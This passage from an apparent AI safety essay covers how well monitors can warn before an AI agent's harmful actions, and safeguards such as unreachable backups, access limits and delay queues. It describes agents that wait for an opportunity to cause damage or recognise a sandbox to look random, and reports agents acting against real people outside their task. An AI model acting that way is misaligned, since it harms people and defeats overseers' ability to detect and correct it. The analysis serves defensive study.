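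Measuring many states per run and keeping the highest result overestimates the ceiling. If q is really 1% in 30 successive states, and we run 20 continuations from each, there is a 40% chance that at least one estimate will be 10% or more. Repeating the measurement at the chosen state with new continuations, and using only the new result, corrects this.

The results also help identify the cause. If q was high well before the failure but the monitor's score was low, the monitor is missing information that the state contains, and better features or probes could help. If q stayed low until the last step, better features or probes probably won't help, and the agent may have made a random jump, met an outside event, or waited for an opportunity. A sandbox that reproduces the last state faithfully can help separate these cases, because an agent that deliberately took an opportunity should usually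 take it again, while a random jump will almost never repeat. However, a deliberate agent that recognises the sandbox will look just like one that made a random jump.

Most operators will have few serious failures to study. If 11 out of 20 came with enough warning, the estimated ceiling is 55%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 74%. Even if all 20 came with enough warning, up to 14% of failures could still come without it.

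A working monitor distorts the sample as well. In the example with the direct jump, halting the agent on 90% of its visits to C prevents most of the failures that give warning, so only 10% of the remaining deletions pass through C. An operator who counted only the remaining deletions would put the ceiling at 10% instead of 53%. The operator can correct this by continuing copies of the halted runs in isolation and adding their failures to the count. No correction can account for kinds of failure that have never happened, so the estimate is of little use for an agent that is still waiting for its first opportunity.

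### Safeguards that need no warning

Failures above the ceiling need safeguards that work all the time. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if an action has no downside and would help in a disaster, one should take it without waiting for a warning. Some safeguards for agents come close to this. Backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, unlike those lost at PocketOS, would make many deletions recoverable.

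Limiting access also works without a forecast and, unlike monitoring, doesn't depend on noticing trouble in time. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work, including real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

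A compulsory delay can raise the ceiling. Suppose every deletion by the four-state agent must wait in a queue for ten steps, and a reviewer cancels 90% of the harmful ones. Deletions that used to come straight from normal work now spend ten steps in a state where q is 1 unless someone intervenes, so there are ten steps of warning before every failure. The average time between failures rises from 4,766 steps to about 47,600, whichever route the agent takes and whatever its reasons.

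The delay also holds up legitimate deletions, so it makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo. It protects only against actions that go through the queue. An operator therefore needs to find out which of the agent's other tools could cause the same damage immediately, and either put them behind the same delay or remove them.
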